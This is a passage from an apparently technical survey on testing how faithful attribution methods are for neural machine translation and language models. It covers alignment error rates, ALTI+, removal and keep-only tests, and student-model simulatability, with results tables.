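| Method | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Gradient size | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Gradient size, smoothed | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Gradient times input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient times input, smoothed | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

For comparison, two tools built for alignment, fast-align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

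Without smoothing, multiplying the gradient by the input was the best method on the convolutional network and by far the worst on the transformer. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the transformer being highly non-linear, which makes the gradient at a single point a poor guide to how the model behaves nearby. Smoothing attention in the same way raised its error rate on the transformer to 55.8%, so averaging over noise doesn't improve every method. The researchers chose the amount of noise using 30 of the German–English test sentences, which may make the smoothed transformer results look slightly better than they should.

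They also had the models generate their own translations. Smoothed gradient times input then had an error rate of 26.6% on the German-to-English transformer, compared with 50.2% for attention. These translations had no human alignments, so the reference alignments came from an automatic tool, which makes errors of its own.

An example from Ding and colleagues shows how an alignment test can favour the less informative score. The German word "nur" ("only") had no counterpart in the English reference translation. When the model scored "should", the size of the gradient for "nur" was large, while the signed score was strongly negative, meaning that "nur" made "should" less likely. They preferred the signed score because nobody would align the two words. But the unsigned score correctly showed that "nur" had a large effect, and they acknowledge that this score is good enough for analysing errors.

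Their paper ends by warning that an alignment error may mean that the model never learned the correspondence, that the method failed to recover it, or that the alignment itself is ambiguous. They couldn't separate these three explanations, and later work often overlooked the warning. They suggested that researchers might do better to test such methods on tasks with clearer answers, such as subject-verb agreement. In 2022, Yin and Neubig used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for a test of this kind.

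### Errors that explained the model

In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) asked why attention aligned words so badly. They trained a six-layer German-to-English transformer and used the same 508 aligned sentence pairs. In the best layer, 60.6% of the errors were ones in which a target word was matched to the end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark.

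These tokens carry almost no information about the source, which turned out to be their function. Attention multiplies each token's weight by a vector, called the value vector, and adds up the results. The value vectors of these tokens had lengths close to zero, so a large weight on them added almost nothing from the source, and the decoder had to rely on the prefix. The token with this function was not always the same across five training runs, and in one run it was the final full stop.

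Most of the target words with this pattern were ones people would also predict from context. For example, the model relied heavily on "ladies" when scoring "gentlemen" in "ladies and gentlemen". More than half of the attention went to the two uninformative tokens for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, 9.4% of determiners such as "the", and 4.5% of auxiliary verbs.

When Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the weights on the two tokens to zero, the alignment error rate (AER) fell from 47.7% to 39.3%. The corrected map agrees better with human alignments, but it hides what the errors had revealed, which is that the model was making little use of the source at those steps. A test on a classifier couldn't have revealed this, because a classifier has no previously generated words to rely on instead of the source.

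### How ALTI+ follows the source and the prefix

An alignment leaves out the prefix. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALTI+, which covers the prefix and tracks contributions through every layer of an encoder-decoder transformer.

Each attention layer produces a vector v by adding up transformed vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, one from each position it reads. ALTI+ gives each of them a share according to how close it is to the sum:

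cⱼ = max(0, ‖v‖ − ‖v − uⱼ‖) / (the same quantity summed over all positions)

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose v = (4, 2) is the sum of u₁ = (3, 1) and u₂ = (1, 1). Then ‖v‖ is 6, and the distances from v to u₁ and u₂ are 2 and 4. Subtracting these distances from ‖v‖ gives 4 and 2, so u₁ gets two-thirds of the credit and u₂ gets one-third.

In a decoder layer, one of the vectors in the sum carries the information the decoder already had from the prefix, so the shares cover both the source and the prefix. ALTI+ then multiplies the shares along each route through the layers and adds the products. This gives each target token a set of scores, one for each source and prefix token, that add up to 1. CAGE later used a similar method for routes through generated words.

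Following the routes through the encoder matters because the encoder mixes information from different words. In the last encoder layer of a German-to-English model, only 41% of the vector at each position came from the token at that position. A map that stops at the encoder's output can therefore attribute information to "tired" that came from neighbouring words.

Ferrando and colleagues measured AER only for the method's cross-attention shares in the fifth of six layers. The error rate, averaged over five training runs, was 38.8%, compared with 47.7% for raw attention and 41.4% for an earlier method based on vector length. But ignoring the two uninformative tokens had already reached 39.3% on the same test, so by this measure the much more elaborate method was hardly an improvement.

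The main advantage of ALTI+ is that it also measures how much each output word depends on earlier output words, which AER doesn't measure. In a Spanish-to-English example, ALTI+ showed that "for" depended on the earlier word "thanks", and "Williams" on "Mr." It also showed that a multilingual model relied less on the source when translating from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. Other researchers have since used ALTI+ to detect hallucinated translations.

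Like attention, ALTI+ leaves out the final step, in which the model converts its last vector into a probability for each word. It therefore gives the same explanation for every candidate word at a position and can't show why the model preferred "fatiguée" to "fatigué".

### Alignments in large language models

These studies date from when most translation systems had a separate encoder and decoder, and the attention between the two was an obvious place to look for alignments. Decoder-only language models don't have this encoder-decoder attention.

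In an early attempt to read word alignments from a language model, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024, *Salute the Classic*) trained Llama 2 to translate from German to English. They found that averaged attention tended to align different target tokens with the same source token, and concluded that the attention weights were unsuitable for extracting alignments.

Averaging was probably a large part of the problem. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations, called *heads*, in parallel, and they do different jobs. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes "source heads" that focus on the source text and others that focus on cues such as a colon or the name of a language. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) identified heads that map source tokens to target tokens in several language models.

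Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, use such heads in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. The system releases a drafted word only if the heads point to a part of the source that the speaker has already finished. The researchers picked 8 of the 336 heads in Google's Gemma 4 E4B. For English to German, the chosen heads pointed to the right source token 90.4% of the time, compared with 68.5% for all heads together. The chosen heads were right 93.5% of the time for Chinese and 91.9% for Italian.

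These figures look far better than the older error rates, but they measure something easier. They count only target tokens that have a counterpart in the source, so they leave out words that the model wrote because of the prefix. The researchers also chose the heads because they agreed with alignments. On a separate set of 78 test prompts, an average of only 17% of the attention from drafted words went to the source. Most of the rest went to the instruction and the translation so far, which the alignment test doesn't cover.

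Better alignment didn't produce better translations either. The system scored 0.879 on an automatic quality measure with the 8 chosen heads and 0.885 with all 336. The heads determine only when the system releases a word, and using the chosen ones shortened the delay by about a tenth of a second.

The reference alignments came from another language model, GPT-5-mini. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such references. A person checked 50 English-to-Chinese examples that a different language model had aligned. The errors included links from text to the source passage when the text didn't translate anything there. Replacing the aligner with another model barely changed which heads ranked highest, and for Chinese, 48 of the top 50 were the same. This suggests that chance errors had little effect on the ranking, but two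 language models could easily make the same kind of false link.

Agreement with an alignment also doesn't show how much a head affects the output. *Translation Heads* (2026) searches for important heads without alignments, by measuring how much each head helps to recover the correct next token. Only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total. The heads that carried the choice of target language were mostly different from those that carried the sentence's meaning, and good translation required both. For translations out of English, switching off the language heads made quality collapse, while switching off the meaning heads lowered it more gradually. A word alignment doesn't record the choice of language, so an alignment test could easily miss heads that the translation depends on.

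### What agreement with a known answer is worth

An alignment records which words a bilingual person thinks correspond, so an explanation's agreement with it measures plausibility. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) treats agreement this way, and Ferrando and colleagues note that a faithful explanation and a human-like alignment do not imply each other.

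In the model with the planted "However", for example, removing that word changed "tu" to the formal form, so a faithful map would give "However" a high score. A bilingual annotator would instead align "Tu" with "you". AER therefore penalizes the faithful map and gives a perfect score to a map that missed the fault. This makes AER least reliable when a model translates for odd reasons, which is when a developer most needs an explanation.

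The test sets make this problem easy to overlook. *OTTAWA* notes that they consist of clean translations, in which few words lack a counterpart. Under forced decoding, the model also scores a human translation instead of its own output, which may contain mistakes. A method could do well on hundreds of such pairs without being tested on an omission or an invented phrase.

Poor agreement can still be useful evidence against a method. If a model regularly translates rare names and numbers correctly, it must be using the source, since they can rarely be predicted from the prefix. A map that repeatedly attributes them to other words is probably wrong. The 77.7% error rate for gradient times input is similarly suspicious, because smoothing the same score on the same model reduced it to 36.4%. The smoothing used alignments from only 30 sentences, to set the noise, so the correspondences must have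 been present in the model. As with a probe, that doesn't prove that the model used them for every word.

Planted faults provide stronger evidence because the researchers know the cause and can remove it. But "However" was a single conspicuous word at the start of the source, so finding it is only weak evidence that the method can find faults that depend on several words together. The SOCRAT paper also gives only an example of the discovery, not how often the method found the fault across many sentences. Bastings and colleagues ran a more systematic test of this kind on classifiers, using planted tokens and a ranking they could check for every text.

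Researchers could also give a translation system a fault that no classifier can have, because its cause is in the prefix (the French words already written). They could alter the training data so that an unusual French word early in a sentence makes the model write a particular wrong word later, regardless of the English source. A faithful map should then give the earlier French word a high score. Any method that scores only the source would fail, and so would any test based on word alignments.

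## Tests that remove words or keep only the important ones

A *removal test* can check an explanation without a right answer known in advance, which comparison with a word alignment or a planted fault requires. A researcher deletes the words the explanation ranks highest, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. If the explanation is faithful, deleting these words should change the output more than deleting others. In a *keep-only test*, the researcher deletes everything except the top-ranked words, and the output should stay almost the same.

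### The two tests on a classifier

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out the most common versions of both tests. If r is the set of words that the explanation selects, then

comprehensiveness = p(c | x) − p(c | x without r)

sufficiency = p(c | x) − p(c | r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the score for the removal test, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the score for the keep-only test, and lower is better despite the name.

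Suppose a classifier gives "The nurse is tired" a 0.95 probability of being negative. The probability is 0.45 for "The nurse is" and 0.90 for "tired" alone. An explanation that selects "tired" has a comprehensiveness of 0.50 and a sufficiency of 0.05, both good scores.

An attribution method ranks words but doesn't determine how many to select. DeYoung and colleagues therefore averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and also scored random rankings for comparison. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for a plain gradient, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random rankings. Attention scored lowest of the three methods on this removal test, although it agreed best with the words that annotators had marked in those reviews.

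LIME had the best removal score on six of the seven datasets, and gradients beat attention on all seven. In the keep-only test, LIME again led on six, but attention beat gradients on five.

### The same tests on written text

A translation has no class probability, so researchers need another measure of change. Under forced decoding, they can use the log-probability of the token that the explanation is about:

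removal score = log p(yₜ | x, prefix) − log p(yₜ | x without r, prefix)

The keep-only test uses r alone instead of "x without r". Suppose the model gives "fatiguée" a probability of 0.90 with the full source and 0.03 without "tired". The removal score is log(0.90/0.03), or 3.4. If the probability is 0.80 when "tired" is the only source word left, the keep-only score is 0.12. "Tired" passes both tests even though the feminine ending depends on "infirmière", because both tests keep the French prefix, which includes "infirmière".

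Under free decoding, the usual measure is the fall in BLEU:

removal score = BLEU(translation of x) − BLEU(translation of x without r)

BLEU compares each translation with a human reference, so a drop in BLEU measures a loss of quality. If a word causes a mistranslation, deleting it may raise BLEU even though the word had a large influence. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) describes a version of the test for language models that avoids this problem by comparing the new output with the model's original output.

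Removal and keep-only tests can disagree. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (Xu and Durrett, 2021) gives two examples from a news summary. Without the article, the model gave "Cameron" a probability of 0.01 as the word after "David". With only the word "minister" from the article, the probability rose to 0.90. But masking "minister" in the full article left the probability of "Cameron" at 0.99, presumably because other words also pointed to Cameron. The first part of the name "Sadiq" showed the opposite pattern. Keeping only "Khan" left the probability of that first part at 0.01, while masking "Khan" in the full article lowered it from 0.97 to 0.38.

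Some output words don't depend on the source. In one set of news summaries, a language model that hadn't seen the article predicted 17.6% of the tokens about as well as the full model did. Deleting source words can't reveal much about such tokens, so Xu and Durrett tested attribution only on tokens that did depend on the article.

Testing a whole attribution map also takes more runs than testing a classifier's explanation, because each column of the map ranks the words differently. With five levels of removal, a classifier needs five altered inputs, but a 25-token translation can need 125. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tests each part of a model's written reasoning in this way, removing up to 20% of the prompt and earlier output. This test takes more computation than the attribution methods it evaluates.

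### Removing source words from translations

He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, applied the removal test to translation. They computed an attribution map using integrated gradients with 300 steps and summed each source word's scores across all target words. They then altered up to five of the top-ranked words in each sentence and measured how far BLEU fell.

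They compared this ranking with four others: random words, content words such as nouns and verbs, words that were frequent in the training data, and words with high attention weights. They also altered the words in three ways:

- *Deletion* took the word out.
- *Masking* replaced its vector with zeros but kept its place in the sentence.
- *Grammatical replacement* put in another word of the same part of speech, which kept the sentence grammatical but usually made it nonsense.

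Deleting words hurt translation most and replacing them grammatically hurt it least, but integrated gradients gave the best ranking of words with all three kinds of alteration. When five words were altered in Chinese-to-English translation, choosing them by integrated gradients lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than choosing them at random, and by about 1 point more than choosing them by attention. Choosing content words or frequent words was barely better than choosing at random. Integrated gradients also gave the best ranking with an older recurrent model and in all six translation directions between English and Chinese, French or Japanese.

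Random choices are an important baseline here because most source words have a counterpart in the translation, so deleting almost any noun lowers BLEU, even if no other target word depended on it. The 4-point gap is therefore more informative than the total fall, which was about half of the original BLEU.

He and colleagues also tried masking one word at a time and scoring it by the change in BLEU. This method did better than integrated gradients when they altered only one word, as expected, since the score and the test were then the same measurement. It did worse when they altered two or more, so the effects of single words predicted their joint effect poorly.

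The test uses only the summed scores, so it doesn't check which words an attribution map connects. A map that connected "tired" with "infirmière" and "nurse" with "fatiguée" could do just as well as the correct one. He and colleagues also used attention in place of SOCRAT, reasoning that the two give similar scores, so their results don't test SOCRAT directly.

### Training a substitute for the translation model

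Keep-only tests are harder to run on translation. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) kept one source word and one prefix word for each prediction, masked the rest and had the translation model predict the next word, which it did very poorly. A sentiment classifier can often predict the right label from "tired" alone, but a translation model has learned to use the whole source and prefix. If it fails on two words, the explanation may have picked the wrong words, or the model may be unable to handle such a short input.

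To separate these possibilities, they trained a new model for which short inputs are normal:

1. They ran the translation model on its training sentences and recorded its predicted word at every step.
2. They used an explanation method to select the most important source and prefix words for each prediction.
3. They trained a substitute model to predict the translation model's word from the selected words alone.
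4. They tested the substitute on new sentences.

The score is the substitute's *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the translation model's word)

A perplexity of 5 means the substitute is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of substitute network and found that they gave similar results.

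These are the perplexities for a German-to-English transformer:

| Method that selected the words | Original model, other words masked | Trained substitute (self-attention network) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 54.3 | 5.5 |
| Gradient size | 193.4 | 10.8 |
| Attention | 196.9 | 13.9 |
| Gradient times input | 13,400 | 119.5 |

The vocabulary had 8,876 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 8,876. Given the words that gradient times input selected, the original model had an even higher perplexity. The substitutes did far better with the same words, which shows that much of the original model's failure did not come from the explanations.

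The substitutes ranked the four methods in the same order on all six translation tasks, but the original model put attention ahead of gradient size on two of them. When Li and colleagues drew random samples from one test set, the original model reproduced its own ranking only 53% to 75% of the time, depending on the sample size, compared with at least 97% for the substitutes.

Unlike the alignment error rate, this score covers target words that have no counterpart in the source, which made up 5% to 9% of the words in three aligned test sets. The two measures mostly agreed, except on a large Chinese-to-English task, where attention had a lower alignment error rate than gradient size (42.1% against 49.3%) but a higher perplexity (27.3 against 16.5).

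This approach is limited because the substitute is a different model. Low perplexity shows that the selected words contain enough information to predict the output, but not that the original model used that information. For example, "tired" would help a substitute predict "fatiguée" even if the translation model had relied on something else.

The selection can also reveal the model's prediction, because gradients and removal scores are computed for the word that the model predicted. If a method happened to select a comma whenever the prediction was "and", the substitute could learn this code, much as users could learn to trust the random highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's invented example. Attention weights can't leak the prediction like this because they are the same for every candidate word, which may have lowered their ranking. But leakage can't fully explain the ranking, because gradient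 times input can also leak the prediction and it came last.

### Speech recognition and speech translation

Removal tests can also work on inputs that aren't words. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) presents an attribution method for models that turn speech into text. These models take a spectrogram as input, which shows how much energy a recording has at each pitch and moment. The method masks thousands of random combinations of small regions of the spectrogram and records how the model's predictions change. It scores the earlier output tokens separately.

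An earlier removal test for speech recognition added noise to the parts of a recording that seemed important for one word, on the assumption that the other words would stay the same. Fucci and colleagues point out that this fails for models that use their own earlier output as input, because one wrong word can change the words after it. They therefore combined the scores for the whole sentence, removed the highest-scoring parts of the spectrogram in steps of 5%, and had the model transcribe or translate the damaged recording from scratch.

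They summarised each test by the area under the resulting curve. For speech recognition, the curve shows the rate of wrong words, so a larger area is better. For translation from English, it shows BLEU, so a smaller area is better.

| Method | Recognition | Into German | Into Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble Noise, an earlier method | 65.0 | 10.9 | 13.0 |
| Masking single points at random | 71.4 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
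| SPES | 92.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| SPES, scoring only the predicted token's probability | 87.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The last row is the most relevant to the difference between classifiers and sequence-to-sequence models. Explanation methods for classifiers usually record the change in one class's probability. SPES instead measures the change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Measuring only the predicted token's probability, as one would with a class, roughly doubled the area for translation, which means the explanations were worse, at least by this test.

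The removal test covered only the spectrogram, though. Fucci and colleagues checked the scores for earlier output tokens by looking at whether those scores made linguistic sense, which tests plausibility. They also compared SPES only with other methods that alter the input, so the results don't show how it compares with gradients or attention.

### Language models

Zhao and Shan (2024) raised the same doubts about general-purpose language models in *ReAGent*, writing that nobody knew whether methods tested on classifiers were faithful for text generation. They proposed a method, also called ReAGent, that replaces random parts of the input with plausible words from another model. In tests on six language models, they found it consistently more faithful than seven established methods.

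"Soft" removal and keep-only tests don't require a cut-off. A token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept in the keep-only test and an 80% chance of being removed in the removal test.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in these tests. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more words, so the output changes less. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 18 for integrated gradients. Random scores also beat integrated gradients in the keep-only test, 0.132 to 0.089 (higher is better).

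Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same number of words on average. They then repeated the tests on one Llama and one Mistral model. Random scores had the lowest average in the keep-only test for both models. In the removal test, ReAGent did about as well as random scores on average. This casts doubt on its earlier lead, although Zhao and Shan had tested different models.

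Language models can also supply facts that are missing from the input. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* describes a removal test in which the model writes a new text and another model judges whether the original output sentence still follows from it. If the deleted fact is about a well-known person, the model can often restore it from memory. The output sentence then still follows from the new text, so the explanation appears to have failed even if it correctly identified the input sentence that the model had used.

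### The objection that damaged sentences are unnatural

The main objection to all these tests is that a sentence with missing words is unlike the sentences the model was trained on. Amara and colleagues warn that the output may change because the input is strange, not because important information is missing. They also note that replacing words with a neutral filler favours explanations that select words very different from the filler.

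*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how much a classifier's reaction to damaged inputs can distort the results. The paper adds a procedure that detects such inputs and changes the classifier's behaviour on them. On one dataset, this raised the average comprehensiveness of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the classifier's performance on intact texts. An ordinary model has no such detector, but it could react to damaged inputs in a similar way by accident.

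The perplexity of 13,400 is direct evidence that the objection holds for extreme keep-only tests in translation. The objection is weaker when most of the sentence remains. He et al. found that the same method performed best under deletion, masking and grammatical replacement, which damage a sentence in different ways. Xu and Durrett removed or kept whole sentences as well as single tokens, and found similar results for natural and unnatural inputs.

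He and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on damaged sentences, using importance scores to find source words that the system had failed to translate. When they flagged 5% of the words, integrated gradients scored 0.248 and attention scored 0.058, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Detection was poor, but the result supports the ranking they found in the removal test.

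One way researchers have tried to answer the objection is to use changes of a kind the model was trained on. Fucci and colleagues' speech models, for example, were trained with masked spectrograms. Another way is to replace words with fluent text instead of deleting them. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that different generators of such replacements gave consistent results, while other ways of replacing tokens did not. The performance of attribution methods still depended on whether the language model had been fine-tuned for the task or trained to follow instructions in general.

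The most thorough solution is a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain), in which researchers delete the top-ranked features from the training data as well as the test data, train a new model and measure how much worse it performs. Damaged inputs are normal for the new model because it was trained on them. DeYoung and colleagues chose to reuse the existing model instead, while Amara and colleagues recommend retraining for text generation. Li and colleagues' substitute is in effect a version of retraining that keeps only the top-ranked features.

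Retraining, however, measures whether the deleted words contained information that the remaining words lack, rather than whether the original model relied on them. Suppose a translation model relies on "her" to choose a feminine noun, and the name "Maria" appears in the same sentence. If researchers delete "her" and retrain, the new model can learn to use "Maria" and may translate just as well. "Her" would then appear unimportant, although the original model depended on it. Retraining also requires a new model for every explanation method and level of removal, which takes a lot of computation for translation.

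Neither version is enough alone, so a method is more credible if it does well both with the original model on mildly damaged input and with a retrained model. In translation, integrated gradients and removing one word at a time have each passed one of these tests, but He and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested different sets of methods.

### Whether classifier rankings carry over

If explanation methods ranked in the same order on classifiers and sequence-to-sequence models, testing them only on classifiers would do little harm. No study has compared the rankings by running the same methods and tests on both a classifier and a translation system. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found that removing words affects different classifiers in different ways. This makes their raw scores hard to compare, so such a study could compare only the order of the methods.

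| Comparison | Classifiers (DeYoung and colleagues) | Models that write text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and attention, removal | Gradients ahead on all seven datasets | Integrated gradients ahead in translation (He and colleagues) |
| Gradients and attention, keep-only | Attention ahead on five of seven | Gradient size ahead in translation, using substitutes (Li and colleagues) |
| Altering the input and gradients | LIME ahead on six of seven in both tests | Removing one word at a time ahead in Li and colleagues' test, but behind integrated gradients in He and colleagues' once they altered two or more words |

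The removal results for gradients and attention agree, and the other results are mixed. But the studies used different gradient methods, and LIME differs from removing words one at a time.

Rankings of explanation methods also vary among models that write text. Gradient times input was by far the worst method in Li and colleagues' translation tests, but Xu and Durrett found it almost as good for summarisation as integrated gradients, their best method. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested explanations of translation by using them to train student models, and attention did better than integrated gradients, while He and colleagues found the opposite. A difference in rankings between a classifier and a translation system might therefore have little to do with the type of output.

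Huang and Chan come closest to a direct comparison, because they ran the same methods on the same two models for both kinds of task. Three datasets required a one-word label, and two required written text. Attention shows the clearest pattern. The table gives attention's rank for each model among nine sets of scores, including the random ones.

| Dataset | Output | Removal | Keep-only |
|---|---|---|---|
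| IMDb film reviews | Label | 2 and 4 | 1 and 2 |
| SST2 film reviews | Label | 8 and 8 | 2 and 2 |
| BoolQ yes-or-no questions | Label | 8 and 7 | 7 and 4 |
| TellMeWhy, questions about stories | Text | 2 and joint 1 | 6 and 6 |
| WikiBio biographies | Text | 3 and 3 | 7 and 6 |

For written text, attention was always in the top three on the removal test and always sixth or seventh on the keep-only test. For labels, it usually did better on the keep-only test. Someone choosing a method by removal scores on SST2 and BoolQ would have rejected attention, although it was among the best on the same test for written text.

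This is a reason to doubt that classifier rankings transfer, but it isn't strong evidence, because the datasets also differ in subject and length, and many of the scores are close together. On SST2, random scores ranked first or second in the removal test, so those rankings may be mostly noise. Huang and Chan tested a single word for labels but averaged over every fifth token for written text, and they didn't include any translation tasks.

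A proper comparison would adapt one pretrained model to several classification tasks and several language pairs. Researchers would run the same attribution methods and remove the same share of the source each time, testing both the original models and retrained ones. They could then check whether the rankings of the methods differ more between classification and translation than between classification tasks. Inseq already provides most of the attribution methods, and public datasets exist for both kinds of task.

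## Training a student model on explanations

If an explanation shows how a model works, it should help someone predict what the model will do. Researchers call this property *simulatability*. They test it by comparing how well people or other models predict a model's outputs with and without explanations. Unlike a removal test, this doesn't require damaged inputs. But the two main studies that applied the idea to translation gave the student model explanations computed from the same text it had to write, which makes their results hard to interpret.

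### From human students to trained models

Hase and Bansal tested how well people could predict a classifier's outputs in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). In the forward version, each person studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next they studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual version, people saw an input and the classifier's prediction, then predicted its output for an altered copy of the input. The researchers collected over 1,000 responses for each version, but many of the differences between explanation methods were not statistically significant.

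People can't easily learn a model's habits from 16 examples. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, therefore replaced them with models, which can train on thousands (this is a different Bansal). A *teacher* model labels each text, an explanation method marks the most important words, and a *student* model learns to copy the teacher's labels:

simulation accuracy = share of new texts on which student and teacher give the same label

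value of explanations = simulation accuracy with explanations − simulation accuracy without them

The student model gets explanations with the text during training but only the text at test time, because an explanation can leak the label. Suppose a method marks the first few words of every positive review and the next few words of every negative one. The marks reveal nothing about how the teacher model made its predictions, but a student given them at test time could determine every label from their position.

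Pruthi and colleagues used this label code as a control. They also tried two ways of learning from explanations. In *attention regularisation*, training penalises the student when its attention differs from the marked words. In *multitask learning*, the student predicts the marks as well as the label.

A student trained on 1,000 reviews with attention regularisation, but given no explanations, agreed with a sentiment classifier on 91.5% of new reviews. Agreement was 93.9% with attention explanations, 92.6% with integrated gradients, 91.3% with LIME and 82.8% with the label code. Attention regularisation might favour attention explanations, but they also worked best for a student without attention once it had 8,000 training reviews.

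The control wasn't perfect, because with 4,000 reviews the same student scored 77.4% with the label code and 71.1% with no explanations. Random marks raised its score to 75.8%, so most of the gain probably came from having an extra task to learn. A real explanation therefore has to raise the score more than random marks do.

The student test also ranked methods differently from the removal and keep-only tests. LIME did best on both of those but was among the weakest on the student test. Pruthi and colleagues say LIME did well on the removal and keep-only tests because it derives its scores from sentences with missing words, which those tests also use.

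They then ran another study with people, in which 30 crowdworkers each saw 60 film reviews, 40 of them with explanations, and predicted the classifier's output for the other 20. They were right 69% of the time after seeing attention explanations, 68% after LIME and 75% after random marks, but these differences were not statistically significant. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) cites the contrast between these results and those of the automated test as confirmation that the automated test doesn't replicate a study with people. Explanations that help train a network may therefore not help a developer.

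*Learning to Scaffold* (2022), which optimises explanations for teaching, states the key assumption that a student trained with good explanations should copy the teacher better than one trained with bad explanations or none. Better copying doesn't prove that the explanations are good, however, because a student can also improve for reasons unrelated to how the teacher works.

### Putting maps into a translation model

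Nourbakhsh and colleagues applied the idea to translation in 2025. They compared attention, the size of the gradient (called *saliency*) and value zeroing, using 200,000 sentence pairs and four language combinations.

*Value zeroing* measures how much a token contributes through attention. It sets the token's value vector (the vector that attention multiplies by the token's weight) to zeros, leaves the calculation of the weights alone, and measures how far the result turns:

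score of token j for position i = 1 − cos(xᵢ without j's value vector, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the vector at position i, and cos is the cosine of the angle between its two versions. If xᵢ changes from (3, 4) to (5, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the score is 0.4. If it changes to (6, 8), the score is 0 because only its length has changed. A token with a large attention weight but a value vector close to zero gets a low score, which avoids a known weakness of raw attention.

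The experiment had four steps:

1. A pretrained translation model processed each source sentence with its human translation, and each method produced an attribution map.
2. The researchers kept only the strongest link for each source token, setting it to 1 and everything else to 0.
3. They trained a new model from scratch, multiplying the map into the raw attention scores in every layer of its encoder.
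4. They tested this student on new sentences, again supplying a map for each one.

The encoder's attention relates source tokens to one another, but the map's columns represent target tokens. The researchers padded the map with zeros to make it fit, so the column for the third target token ended up at the third source position. Multiplying by zero sets the raw score to 0, which still produces a positive weight, so it doesn't block a connection.

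| Map supplied to the student | French–English | Spanish–Italian | German–English | English–Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 28.79 | 29.05 | 16.85 | 13.93 |
| Saliency | 30.02 | 29.07 | 16.74 | 15.43 |
| Value zeroing | 39.95 | 38.40 | 23.69 | 26.35 |
| Attention | 40.00 | 36.74 | 22.41 | 38.67 |
| Matching parts of speech | 43.46 | 40.57 | 21.05 | 21.94 |

On French–English, attention and value zeroing each added about 11 BLEU points, while saliency added just over one. If these gains were a test of the explanations, they would mean that saliency captures much less of how the model translates than the other two methods do.

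The last row undermines that reading. To make this map, Nourbakhsh and colleagues used software to tag every word's part of speech, then put a 1 wherever a source token and a target token had the same one, such as two nouns. No translation model helped produce the map, so it doesn't explain one. Yet it beat every attribution map on French–English and Spanish–Italian, and beat saliency on all four language pairs.

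The comparison isn't quite fair, because the part-of-speech map can have several 1s for each source token, while the attribution maps have one. The part-of-speech map therefore contains more information about the target and removes less of the student's own attention. Even so, a large gain can't by itself show that a map is faithful if a map that wasn't derived from any model can add almost 15 points.

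Matching parts of speech doesn't by itself explain why some attribution maps helped the student, either. On French–English, the attention map contained 26.6% of the part-of-speech links, saliency 25.3% and value zeroing only 14.6%. Saliency contained almost as many of these links as attention but hardly helped the student.

### Eight methods and two teachers

The 2026 study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues was much larger, with 220,000 sentence pairs for each of three directions (German, French and Arabic into English). They took maps from two teachers, Marian-MT (about 74 million parameters) and mBART (610 million). This time they kept the full range of scores, rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1.

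Besides attention, value zeroing and saliency, they tested five methods based on gradients or similar calculations:

- *Gradient times input* and *integrated gradients*.
- *Layer gradient times activation*, which is gradient times input calculated at the encoder's last layer instead of at the input words.
- *DeepLIFT*, which compares the model's response to the input with its response to a reference input, layer by layer.
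- *Gradient SHAP*, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input and random reference points.

They combined each map with the student's raw attention scores by adding the two, multiplying them, averaging them, or replacing the student's scores with the map. Multiplication nearly always worked best, and averaging usually worked worst. The table gives BLEU scores for multiplication in the encoder.

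| Map | Marian-MT: German | French | Arabic | mBART: German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
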